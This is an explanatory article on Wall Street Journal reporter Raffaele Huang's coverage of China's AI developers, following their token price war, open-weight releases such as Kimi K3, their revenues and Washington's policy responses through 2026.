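# Raffaele Huang's reporting on China's AI model race and price war

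## Huang's reporting and the companies it follows

Raffaele Huang is a Wall Street Journal reporter in Singapore who covers Asia's technology companies. According to the National Press Foundation, Huang previously worked in Beijing, mainly covering corporate news about cars and technology. Much of Huang's recent work is about Chinese companies that train their own large AI models, like those behind ChatGPT. They include the technology giants Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, and the startups Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Since 2024 these companies have repeatedly cut prices in response to one another, and several let anyone download their models for free.

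Two events in the autumn of 2022 shaped China's AI model race. In October the US government imposed export controls limiting the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and in November OpenAI launched ChatGPT. According to Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had not come from China, which had published a national AI plan five years earlier. Chinese companies rushed to build their own models, and many started with Llama, a model that the American company Meta had released for download.

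### How developers build and sell a model

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. To train it, a developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights a little each time, so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Both training and inference require compute, the processing power of specialised chips. The developer pays for training before it has sold anything, while inference costs rise with every question a customer sends.

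Models take in and produce text as tokens, each about as long as a short word or part of a longer one. Programmers build a model into their own products through an application programming interface (API), where tokens are the standard billing unit, according to The Star's *TikTok parent ByteDance intensifies China AI rivalry with 85% price cut* (2024). APIs usually have two prices per million tokens, one for input and one for output. Suppose a developer charges $1 per million tokens of input and $4 per million of output. A question of 2,000 tokens with an answer of 500 then costs 0.2 cents each way, or 0.4 cents in all. Such small sums matter only at high volumes. Gordon (2026), in *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze, and a new word*, cites an official Chinese total of 140 trillion tokens a day, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024.

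A developer can also publish a model's weights. Anyone can then download the model, called an open-weight model, and run it on their own machines, usually without paying the developer per token. News articles tend to call such models "open source", even though the training data and code may stay private.

### The articles, from 2024 to 2026

Huang covers chips as well as AI models. *China's Chip Evasions*, a set of three stories by Huang and Tracy Qu, was a 2025 finalist for an award in international reporting. The National Press Foundation lists Huang under the 2024 Hinrich Foundation Award for reporting on trade.

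In *Don't look now, but China's AI sector is catching up fast* (December 2024), Huang and Tracy reported that Chinese startups were closing on the leading American models faster than many in the industry had expected. (The reprint in Mint, an Indian newspaper, gives only the co-author's first name; it is probably Tracy Qu again.) DeepSeek had previewed a model that it compared with OpenAI's o1, and Moonshot and Alibaba had made similar claims about mathematics. The reporters cautioned that the companies had published no papers on these models and that there was no single agreed test. DeepSeek removed some of that doubt a month later, when it released its R1 model for download.

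By July 2025, the Journal reported, multinational banks, oil giants and public universities were already switching to Chinese models that performed nearly as well as American ones at far lower prices. Semafor's *China catching up in AI race against Silicon Valley* (2025) summarises the article and credits it to the Journal without naming a reporter.

At the end of that month, Huang and Liza Lin (2025) reported in *How China Is Girding for an AI Battle With the U.S.* that Beijing was paying for an AI industry that could run without Western technology, and that American restrictions had worked only "to an extent". The occasion was the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where StepFun, a local startup, showed a model that it said needed less compute and memory than others and so suited Chinese chips. The article also covers Huawei, the telecoms company that leads China's chip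 effort. In February 2025 its chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping about "Project Spare Tire", in which Huawei and 2,000 other enterprises aim to make China's semiconductor sector 70% self-sufficient by 2028.

The Wall Street Journal article also cited Morgan Stanley forecasts that domestic makers would account for 82% of AI chips in China by 2027, up from 34% in 2024, and that grid construction would cost $564 billion in the five years to 2030. Official figures showed that more than 600 colleges had approval for AI degrees, up from 35 universities in 2019. But Huang and Lin wrote that much of the AI spending had ended in waste and overcapacity, and that some companies had ordered expensive servers before they had any use for them. Chinese researchers at the conference played down the export controls, but many experts thought the controls would continue to hold China back.

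A month later, Huang and another colleague, Josh Chin, questioned whether the United States and China were pursuing the same goal. *China has a different vision for AI. It might be smarter* (Chin and Huang, 2025), which The Wall Street Journal (2025) published on 30 August, contrasted Silicon Valley's pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or beats human thinking) with Xi's demand for practical, low-cost tools. Chinese models were already grading entrance exams, dispatching police and advising farmers on crop rotation. Chin and Huang called the difference a bet. China could fall far behind if general intelligence arrives soon, but it may get more out of existing AI if general intelligence stays distant. The contrast describes Xi's policy better than it describes the founders, since Z.ai's Tang Jie and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng have both said that humanlike intelligence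 is their goal.

Huang covered the Shanghai conference again in July 2026, this time with Katrina Northrop. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford that keeps a digest of press coverage on China, lists their article under 20 July with the headline "China's Top AI Event Delivers Message to the U.S.: We're Coming for You". In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), who also attended, focused instead on how the industry was building around its shortage of compute.

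The Journal published its longest article on the founders in August 2026. Hindustan Times' *The Brains Who Powered China's Surprising AI Leap* (2026) is a reprint dated 21 August, and the Greek newspaper To Vima also carries the article, without a byline. Its central finding is that the Chinese advance grew gradually out of about 25 years of research, much of it at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and close imitation of American work.

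None of the articles under Huang's byline is about the price war. The details of who cut which prices, and when, come from the companies and other outlets.

### Six model developers

Two of the startups trace their origins to the same Tsinghua laboratory. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, spun Z.ai out of the lab in 2019, a year after Beijing cleared the way for university researchers to start companies. Its models are called GLM. The Journal reported that by mid-2025 Tang had raised about $1.25 billion from Chinese technology giants, venture capital and state-backed funds. *DeepSeek Gave China AI a Jumpstart. How Today's Players Stack Up*, in Barron's, names Tencent and Alibaba among the backers and notes that Washington put the company on an export blacklist. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

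Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, was Tang's student. The two developed machine-learning algorithms together at Tsinghua, and Tang nominated Yang for the university's top academic award. After a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, Yang returned to China and helped with Tang's research while planning his own company. Moonshot makes the Kimi models. Its backers include Alibaba, Tencent and the investment firm HongShan, and it was valued at $18 billion by April 2026.

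In 2023, Liang Wenfeng spun DeepSeek out of the hedge fund he ran, which used AI to analyse markets. The fund financed DeepSeek through V3 and R1, the models that made it well known. In October 2026, DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's support, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026), though reports differed on the size of the round.

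The e-commerce group Alibaba makes the Qwen models and has released many of them with open weights. It funds them from its other businesses. Gordon reports that capital spending of 123 billion yuan ($17 billion) in 2025 contributed to a 66% fall in Alibaba's net income.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has kept most of its models private and competes through products, above all the chatbot Doubao, which reached 100 million daily users over the Chinese New Year holiday in February 2026. Because the company is privately held, it faces less pressure from shareholders over profit.

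Baidu, best known for its search engine, moved first with its chatbot Ernie Bot, which it funds from its existing business. But by May 2024 Doubao, which was less than a year old, had more regular monthly users on Apple's iOS than Ernie Bot, according to data that Fortune (2024) cited.

The six companies compete, but some are linked by investment and shared techniques. Tencent has invested in Z.ai and Moonshot and is backing DeepSeek, while selling its own models. Moonshot built DeepSeek's methods into its later Kimi models, and DeepSeek adopted a training technique that Moonshot had improved.

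### Where the information comes from

Huang and Lin attribute the Spare Tire story to "people familiar with the meeting", so readers can't check what Ren said to Xi, though they can see in 2028 whether China reaches 70%. The same article also uses material that anyone can look up. For instance, researchers at the Hoover Institution and Stanford traced the backgrounds of more than 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that over half had never left China to study or work. This finding helps balance the August 2026 article, which gives more space to people who returned from America, such as Yang and a Google researcher whom ByteDance hired.

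The August article mixes its sources in much the same way. Kevin Zhong, who once worked with Tang's team, speaks on the record about a lab where researchers sometimes stayed until 3 a.m. Unnamed people describe the worried calls Yang took from investors after R1. The article also directly quotes Liang's remarks at a DeepSeek meeting in May without indicating who passed them on. The quotations may well be accurate, since the Journal has a reputation to lose, but readers have to take them on trust.

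Company statements are different because the speaker is known and has something to sell. Z.ai said that its GLM-5.3 model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cybersecurity. The Journal attributed the claim to the company and cited no outside test. Anthropic accuses Z.ai and Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Neither company has commented. Anthropic competes with them and so has an interest in making the accusation, but people at Chinese developers told the Journal that distillation is common worldwide and that some Chinese companies might use it more aggressively than American ones.

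Both disputes are about security, which the Journal mostly covers as national security, focusing on who holds the technology and whether Washington should ban Chinese models. After Anthropic introduced Mythos, which can find flaws in software, some Chinese officials likened it to a nuclear weapon of the AI era. The Journal gives much less space to whether a model might itself do harm. Huang and Lin's article mentions this only in a remark that OpenAI had delayed an open model for more safety testing.

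### Capability, usage and revenue

Headlines about an AI "race" combine three things that can change independently. One is capability, meaning what the best model can do. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which is building the visible part of websites and only one skill among many. Axios based its headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) on that release. A Stanford report quoted by Futurism put the top American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026, and in August industry leaders in both countries told the Journal that China's best model was months behind. Elon Musk had predicted that China would not match Fable until early 2027, and Tang replied on X that it "won't take that long."

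Chinese developers have done better on usage. Fortune (2026) reported that at one point in mid-July 2026, all of the top five models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among models from many companies, were Chinese. Programmers who can switch models at will are probably more sensitive to price than most customers, so the ranking overstates the wider popularity of cheap models. But mainstream companies have also adopted Chinese models. Airbnb has used Qwen for customer service, and the American startup Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi. No marketplace ranking records uses such as the exam grading and crop advice that Chin and Huang described.

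The gap is widest in revenue. Z.ai's annual recurring revenue, which projects current subscriptions over a year, had reached $1 billion by July 2026, according to people familiar with its operations. That was about twice DeepSeek's figure. Anthropic's annual revenue was $65 billion in the same month, according to investors the company had briefed. All of these numbers come from insiders, but Z.ai is now a listed company, so its published accounts will show whether the $1 billion figure was accurate. In 2025, Z.ai had revenue of 724 million yuan ($104.8 million) and lost 4.7 billion yuan, more than six times its revenue. By April 2026, Z.ai, Alibaba and Baidu were all raising prices.

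## Why Chinese developers cut prices and whether the cuts can last

The Journal has mostly written about prices in passing. According to ChinaTechNews' *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026), the Journal reported in July 2026 that companies which had spent a year competing to use more AI were now shopping for the cheapest model that could do the job. Its August article on the founders, which To Vima also carries, quotes Laila Khawaja of the research firm Gavekal Technologies as saying that Chinese companies pursue "cost-efficiency to the extreme". Low costs and thrifty customers help explain why Chinese models are cheap, but a company would cut a price by 97% in a day only if it had competitors.

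### The cuts of May 2024

DeepSeek started the price war in May 2024 with its V2 model, which cost 1 yuan per million input tokens. The larger companies soon followed. ByteDance priced its best Doubao model at 0.8 yuan ($0.11) per million tokens, which it claimed was 99% below the industry average for business customers, according to *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024).

On 21 May, a week after ByteDance's announcement, Alibaba cut the prices of nine Qwen models by up to 97%. Within hours, Baidu made two of its lighter models, Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite, free, according to Le's *Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance heat up price war in China’s AI market*. The next day iFlytek, which has its own chatbot, advertised a new price of 0.21 yuan per 10,000 tokens, or 21 yuan per million, about 26 times ByteDance's price.

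Alibaba made its steepest cut to Qwen-Long, a model for long documents, whose input price fell from 20 yuan per million tokens to 0.5 yuan. For a company running 10 million tokens of contracts through it, the cut would lower the cost from 200 yuan to 5 yuan, compared with 8 yuan on Doubao. Saving 195 yuan once hardly matters to a business, but a customer who ran the same job every hour would save about 1.7 million yuan a year.

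Alibaba could also hope to earn the money back through its cloud business, the largest in China, because customers who came for a cheap model might go on to rent servers. A startup that sells only a model can't make up for price cuts this way.

### Cuts and increases since 2025

Prices kept falling in 2025. Baidu made its chatbot free from April, and Alibaba halved the price of Qwen3-Max late in the year. By then the average list price in China was 6.8 yuan per million tokens, according to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute.

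In March 2026 the cloud arms of Alibaba and Baidu raised their prices for AI compute by 34%, and in April Tencent announced a 5% rise, citing growing demand and the cost of hardware. Z.ai raised its price by 10% when it released GLM-5.1. The newsletter China AI Dispatch reported these increases in *The Price War Is Over* (2026) and interpreted them as the end of the price war.

In late May, DeepSeek made a 75% discount on its V4-Pro model permanent, and the phone and car maker Xiaomi cut the prices of its MiMo V2.5 models by up to 99%. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) describes the cuts that followed in June. Tencent cut the price of one of its models by nearly 70%, MiniMax halved the price of its new M3 series, and ByteDance introduced a smaller video model at half the price of the standard version. Alibaba offered 50% off Qwen3.7-Max for a midyear shopping festival.

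DeepSeek then began raising prices. At the end of June it announced a surcharge that doubled prices on weekdays from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 p.m. to 6 p.m., Beijing time. *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026) described this as a reversal. On 6 August the company warned of a "relatively large increase", according to *DeepSeek to increase prices for AI services* (Cheng, 2026). A week later it announced that V4-Pro's output price at peak hours would rise to 27 yuan per million tokens, compared with a previous standard price of 6 yuan.

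In September DeepSeek reversed part of the price increase on its smaller Flash models. *DeepSeek宣布降价！最高降幅60%* (Liu, 2026) gives the prices at each stage. The table applies them to a 10-million-token job for an AI agent. An agent is a program that works through a task in many steps, so it rereads the same text many times. The job uses 1 million tokens of new input, 1 million of output, and 8 million of stored input, which the model has already processed and can reuse with little computation.

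| Off-peak price in yuan per million tokens | Stored input | New input | Output | Cost of the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-August 2026 | 0.02 | 1 | 2 | 3.16 yuan |
| From mid-August | 0.05 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6.40 yuan |
| From 10 September | 0.02 | 1 | 4 | 5.16 yuan |

The job still costs 63% more than it did in early August, even though DeepSeek advertised the September change as a price cut. All of these prices double at peak hours.

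Moonshot made the boldest price increase when it launched Kimi K3 in July at 100 yuan ($15) per million output tokens, more than three and a half times the price of its previous model. High-priced flagship models like K3 have made the whole market look more expensive. CAICT's average price almost doubled to 13.46 yuan in the first half of 2026, before K3 came out. But the institute counts each model at its launch price, so the average probably leaves out later discounts such as DeepSeek's.

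The most recent overall account is TMTPost's *价格战在中国大模型行业结束了，但成本战才刚开始* ("The price war in China's large-model industry is over, but the cost war has just begun"), from November 2026. Five Chinese developers released models within ten days in October. Four kept their previous prices, while Moonshot priced Kimi K3.1 Pro about a third below K3. A million output tokens now cost 4 yuan on MiniMax's M3.1 Flash and 68 yuan on K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek's Flash model is far better than V2 but costs 1 yuan per million tokens of new input off-peak, the same as V2 did when the price war began.

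### Three kinds of price cut

A developer may cut its price because its model has become cheaper to run, and it can keep the lower price for as long as the saving lasts. DeepSeek's September cut is an example. The company said that V4.1 Flash needed a quarter as much high-speed memory for stored text as the previous generation, according to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026), which was adapted from an article in the Chinese outlet LatePost. The price of stored input fell by 60%, much more than the price of output.

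Some price cuts are temporary promotions, such as Alibaba's festival offer, and customers who build a product around the discount need to plan for the normal price. A developer may also sell below cost to win customers, but it then needs money from elsewhere and will eventually have to raise the price, lower its costs or give up.

Whether a price is below cost depends on which costs are counted. Running costs include chips, electricity, storage and maintenance, but not research, training or most salaries. Zhou reports that DeepSeek sets prices to recover what it spends on equipment within ten months. If the equipment lasts five years, or 60 months, it brings in six times what it cost. Equipment then takes up one sixth of revenue, which leaves a gross margin of about 83% before electricity and other running costs. The Information, a technology news site, put the actual margin on DeepSeek's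 API at 82.9% for the first seven months of 2026.

This is hard to reconcile with what an industry insider said in June in Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026), that DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of the electricity alone. Both figures come from unnamed people, and the seven-month average could hide a thinner margin after the May cut. But the higher figure is more credible because it matches a pricing rule that Liang explained to investors.

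Xiaomi's price cuts are harder to explain. The largest was 99%, and its model chief said that the company still breaks even at the new prices. If every price had fallen by 99%, breaking even would mean that the old prices were at least 100 times what the model now costs to run, which would be extraordinary. A 99% cut is much easier to believe for stored input, for which DeepSeek charges a fiftieth of its price for new input. Employees at model developers also told LatePost that Xiaomi sets prices mainly by cost.

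So the cut may well pass on lower running costs, as Xiaomi's model chief implied, but breaking even on those costs would leave nothing to pay for training the next model. eWeek's *DeepSeek V4 Pushes China’s AI Rivals to Slash Prices* cites a warning that the cut may be hard to sustain unless heavier use produces lasting customers. Xiaomi can cover a shortfall with money from phones and cars, and a small loss on AI might not show in its group accounts.

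Even an expensive model can be priced below cost. Openzeka, a distributor of Nvidia chips, tested K3 on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. Zhou calculates that, at public rental rates, processing a million tokens of input and a million of output would cost about $17.70. Moonshot now charges 81 yuan, or about $12, for the same amount on K3.1 Pro, a model of the same size. The company surely pays less than the public rate and has probably tuned its servers better, so the gap doesn't prove that it is losing money. But K3.1 Pro, China's most expensive model, may well earn a thinner margin than DeepSeek's cheap models.

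### Whether prices must keep falling

The argument that prices will keep falling depends on models becoming alike, customers being able to switch easily, and large companies being able to fund losses for longer than startups. If all three hold, a developer that charges more than the price of the cheapest adequate model will lose customers, and even an efficient startup may have to match a price below its own costs.

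Bank of America analysts whom Jiang quoted in June saw "limited capability gaps" among Chinese developers. The Financial Times has argued, according to Digital Today, that if models perform similarly, the cheapest one that is good enough will soon set the price. Yet Moonshot raised its price and still grew, which suggests that customers saw a difference worth paying for, at least for a few months. Its annual recurring revenue rose from $300 million in June to nearly $1 billion in September, according to media reports cited by TMTPost.

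Price per token is also a poor way to compare what models cost to use. In tests by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, the September version of V4.1 Flash generated about 89,000 tokens per task, 62% more than V4-Pro. The extra tokens offset part of its price advantage. In October DeepSeek released a version that generated fewer tokens, and the cost per task fell from $0.40 to $0.26 with no change in the price per token. K3.1 Pro costs about $2.11 per task, roughly eight times as much, but it can be worth paying for difficult work because using the cheaper model saves nothing if the task fails.

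Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model, and OpenRouter offers hundreds of alternatives, so switching looks easy. But many customers divide their work between models and keep an expensive one for the hard parts. Cursor estimated that building a web browser would cost a little over $10,000 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone, and $1,339 with its own model and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 together. In September DeepSeek handled 58% of the tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway, another marketplace, but received only 6.6% of the spending. TMTPost reports that schools, hospitals and legal institutions in China often care more about keeping their data on their own premises than about price.

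Large companies can afford losses that would ruin a startup. ByteDance may make capital investments of up to $70 billion in 2026, according to Huxiu's *中国AI涨价美国降价* (2026). But the cloud giants were also among the first to raise prices in spring 2026, because compute was scarce. When all its chips are in use and there are no more to buy, even a rich company has to give up higher-priced sales to serve customers at low prices. Alibaba and Tencent have also had to raise cash for their AI spending, Alibaba by issuing shares and Tencent by selling part of its stake in the video company Kuaishou.

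Open weights also limit prices, because other companies can host a popular model and undercut its developer. In June Tencent cut the price of DeepSeek's V4 models on its own cloud by up to 97.5%. The case that prices will fall is therefore strongest for routine work that several open-weight models can do, and much weaker for difficult tasks or while chips remain scarce.

### Revenue and listings

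In January, Z.ai became the first Chinese startup of its kind to go public. Gordon (2026), in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, reports that its shares had risen more than 1,100% by mid-July, at times valuing the company at over 1 trillion Hong Kong dollars ($127.6 billion). The shares fell 40% in two days when Moonshot launched K3. Investors apparently believed that Z.ai could lose customers as quickly as it had gained them.

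Z.ai has raised its prices three times this year, which its chief executive, Zhang Peng, called a return to normal commercial value. Yicai, the financial news outlet that published Liu's article, reported in September that Z.ai's revenue for the first half of 2026 exceeded its total for 2025 but fell short of market expectations. The $1 billion in annual recurring revenue reported for July equals about $83 million a month. If that figure is right and sales hold steady, the accounts for the second half should show roughly $500 million in revenue.

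The strain is clearer at MiniMax, which also listed in Hong Kong in January. Its revenue grew by 283% to $117 million in the first half of 2026, but its gross margin was only 17.8%. That left about $21 million to pay for $297 million of research and development, and its adjusted net loss was $293 million. MiniMax would have lost money even at DeepSeek's margin, because research and development cost more than twice its revenue.

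DeepSeek's annualised revenue has passed $1 billion, up from less than $500 million a few months earlier, and it is preparing to list in Shanghai. It raised 105.5 billion yuan in October, and state-owned investors' share of the company grew from 2% to 27%. At a meeting in May, some investors had asked Liang whether he could make much money while giving away DeepSeek's methods. "I'm not worried about competition because the market is big enough," he replied. StepFun has chosen to avoid competing on API prices as far as possible and wants to make its money by putting models into phones and cars.

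### Sales abroad and American prices

Chinese customers use a lot of AI but pay little for it. China counted 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. AI Proem's *Part II*, a newsletter article on Chinese models as a business, describes a market where giants such as ByteDance and Alibaba give away office software and competition pushes prices toward zero.

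Sales abroad are therefore attractive, and Chinese developers can charge more there and still be cheap. In one week in July, Chinese models accounted for 57% of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said his company had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM. But Congress is examining how American companies use Chinese models, and experts cited in CNA's *China's cheaper AI tokens a double-edged sword for Asian businesses* (2026) said that price is only one consideration for buyers in Asia.

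Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) compared the price of a million output tokens on DeepSeek's V4-Flash, 28 cents, with $25 on Opus 4.8. American developers have responded to the Chinese cuts. Around the end of July OpenAI cut the price of its small Luna model by 80%. In August Anthropic cancelled a planned 50% increase for Sonnet 5, Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash at half the price of its predecessor, and OpenAI lowered the output price of GPT-5.6 Sol from $30 to $20.

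It is hard to say how much of this is due to China. OpenAI said that its models had become cheaper to run, and American companies also compete with one another. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) presents the cheaper models as an effort to keep customers who were switching to Chinese ones. Technology analyst Jack Gold was more hesitant to call it a price war, pointing out in an AFP article carried by B360 Nepal that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public and needed to start showing a profit. Some of the cuts were promotions. OpenAI guaranteed Sol's lower price for only three months, and Google's half-price offer ends on 1 January 2027.

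## What open-weight release means and why Chinese companies chose it

Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3 through its API, but since 27 July 2026 anyone has been able to download the model's weights for free. Customers who use the API send their text to Moonshot's servers, and Moonshot can raise the price or withdraw the model. Customers who download the weights keep their data to themselves and can adapt the model to their work. Open weights and low prices don't always go together. K3 is open but expensive to use, while ByteDance's Doubao helped start the price war as a closed model, meaning its developer keeps the weights private.

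### What Moonshot released

Open-source software comes with its code, so others can study and rebuild it. For an AI model, that would mean publishing the training data and training code as well as the weights. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) calls this uncommon. Moonshot published 1.56 terabytes of weights for K3, but according to Nvidia's page for the model, it has not disclosed how much training data it used or how it collected and labelled that data. Programmers can therefore modify K3, but they can't recreate it or check what it was trained on.

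Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) makes the model free to use, with one large exception. A business that sells access to models, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use, according to the clause quoted in Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). A law firm with revenue of $500 million could run K3 for its own staff without paying, but a cloud company with $25 million would need an agreement to sell access to it. The licence for K2, a year earlier, required only that large products display the model's name.

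Few people have the hardware to run K3 themselves, so most who want it will still pay a provider per token. The weights alone would fill the memory of about 50 laptops with 32 gigabytes each. An anonymous commenter on Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3*, guessed that suitable hardware costs around $1 million. Moonshot recommends 64 or more AI chips working together for a service with many users, according to Northflank, a cloud company that helps customers run the model.

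### From R1 to K3

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, its licence let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, including for profit. Meinhardt and colleagues write that users liked R1 because it was free, adaptable and good enough for many jobs, even where other models were better. Investors saw a threat to chip sales, and Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in US stock market history. Chinese rivals came under pressure to open their models too. Baidu's chief executive had been one of the country's strongest advocates of closed models, but in June 2025 Baidu released the weights of Ernie 4.5.

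That August, the Journal reported that American companies and policymakers feared Chinese open models would become the global standard. OODA Loop's *China's Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley* reproduces part of the article. The Journal compared AI with desktop software, where many early competitors gave way to Microsoft's Windows, and noted that the most advanced product doesn't always win. One weakness of the comparison is that programs written for Windows don't normally run on other systems, whereas programmers can often replace one language model with another by changing a few lines of code.

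OpenAI had released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in early August. How far it trailed the Chinese models depended on the test. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, by 4 December 2025 the larger version of gpt-oss ranked below 22 releases from five Chinese developers on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers. On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines ten tests, it scored 59, ahead of the Arena leader, Z.ai's GLM-4.6, at 56. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on both.

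K3 changed the debate differently from R1. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that Moonshot didn't price K3 as a discount substitute for American models. K3 came second to Anthropic's Fable 5 in one test of office work. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity.

In Washington, K3 revived plans that officials had dropped. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the administration had considered blacklisting several Chinese developers and making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, and Moonshot denied it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

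The New York Times reported that officials also discussed banning American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against restrictions, and the administration backed off for now. In early August it published a framework under which companies can voluntarily submit closed models for government review. The framework does not cover open models, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) notes.

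### How widely people use the models

Nobody can count every use of an open-weight model, because people who run one on their own servers don't have to report it. Downloads are the easiest thing to measure. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of open models by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier, with Chinese developers in the lead. But download counts can differ widely from actual use, because an automated system may fetch the same model every day and a hospital may use a single downloaded copy for years.

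Derivatives are stronger evidence of use because someone has adapted the model, usually by training it further on their own data. *The ATOM Report* found that 70% of new derivatives in February 2026 were based on Chinese models, up from 10% in November 2023. Chinese models' share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in 14 months, though that figure excludes closed models such as Claude.

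Researchers also favour Chinese models when they choose open ones. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined research papers on language models. Among papers that used a single family of models, Qwen appeared in 22% and gpt-oss, released only in August 2025, in 0.7%. Chinese models made up 60.5% of all open-weight use in those papers.

The figures for paying customers are much lower. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, cites data from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending. In July 2026, 6.1% of the businesses that bought AI paid a platform that hosts open models, up from 4.5% in January. Anthropic's share was 43.5%. The 6.1% includes businesses that use American open models but leaves out those that run Chinese ones on their own servers.

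Those companies include large ones such as Thomson Reuters, which built a model from Qwen for document review, a task it previously used Claude for. Harvey, a legal technology company backed by OpenAI, trained its Tenet model on top of K3. Chinese models dominate among people who have already chosen an open model, but most American businesses still buy from Anthropic or OpenAI.

### The business case for giving weights away

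Giving away a model that was expensive to develop makes business sense if free models spread quickly, wide use improves them and gives their developers influence over technical standards, and enough users eventually pay.

Moonshot's history supports the first claim. Its original Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company opened the later ones, according to Interconnected's *Kimi’s Tightrope*. Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, has called openness "necessary" for getting people to use the company's models. One reason is that a foreign company that doesn't trust a Chinese server with its data can run the model itself. But the later Kimi models were also better than the first, so openness wasn't the only reason they attracted more interest.

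The evidence that open release improves a developer's models is weaker. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which bring more adoption. Programmers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen by March 2026. But a company that adapts an open model can keep the result private, and one that runs K3 in-house doesn't have to show Moonshot what its staff ask. Moonshot probably learns more from its own API customers. Developers mostly get back published research, which their rivals can also read. Moonshot, for example, adopted DeepSeek's methods. The loop may therefore help Chinese developers as a group more than the company that paid for the training.

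Chinese companies also have limited influence over standards so far. In its instructions for the 3.8 model, Qwen tells programmers to install OpenAI's software kit and send requests in OpenAI's format. This lets OpenAI's customers try Qwen easily and leave it just as easily.

The hardest part of open-weight release is making money from it. Liang assured investors that the market was big enough, but DeepSeek lost 715 million yuan on revenue of 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, according to figures from The Information that Nolan cites. Tencent, which had no training costs to recover for DeepSeek's V4 model, offered it at a lower price than DeepSeek did.

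Moonshot is trying to solve this problem with its licence for K3. In August the company was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they would earn from hosting K3, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. At Moonshot's list price of $15 per million output tokens, its share would be up to $4.50, and the cloud company would supply the chips.

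For a company short of chips, the extra computing capacity may matter as much as the money. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, said that releasing the weights would "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others had built.

The licence also has drawbacks. When the weights came out, seven companies offered K3 on OpenRouter, but Willison found that most charged the same as Moonshot, so customers could choose a host but gained little from price competition. The licence's revenue-sharing contracts could also make K3 easier to ban. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who has suggested that the law might treat a free download as an exempt transfer of information. A revenue-sharing contract, however, is a business transaction, which sanctions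 could forbid.

### ByteDance and Alibaba

ByteDance has released some open models but keeps most of its models private, partly because it has less to gain from openness than Moonshot. It has Doubao's audience in China and the money to build its own data centres, so it doesn't need foreign programmers to spread its models or other companies to run them.

Alibaba long gave away its smaller Qwen models but sold its best ones, the Max line, only through its own services. That changed in August 2026, when it released the weights for Qwen3.8-Max within a week of the model's launch. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Moonshot and Z.ai had been trading the lead in open models while Alibaba held back its best models.

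The free version of Qwen3.8-Max is more limited than the paid one. It accepts only text, while the paid version also accepts images and video. It can process 262,144 tokens at a time without special adjustment, compared with a million on the paid service. Alibaba also requires a separate licence from companies that earn more than $50 million a year and sell access to the model or coding assistants built on it. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B has no such restriction and can run on a consumer computer.

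### Security objections and the replies

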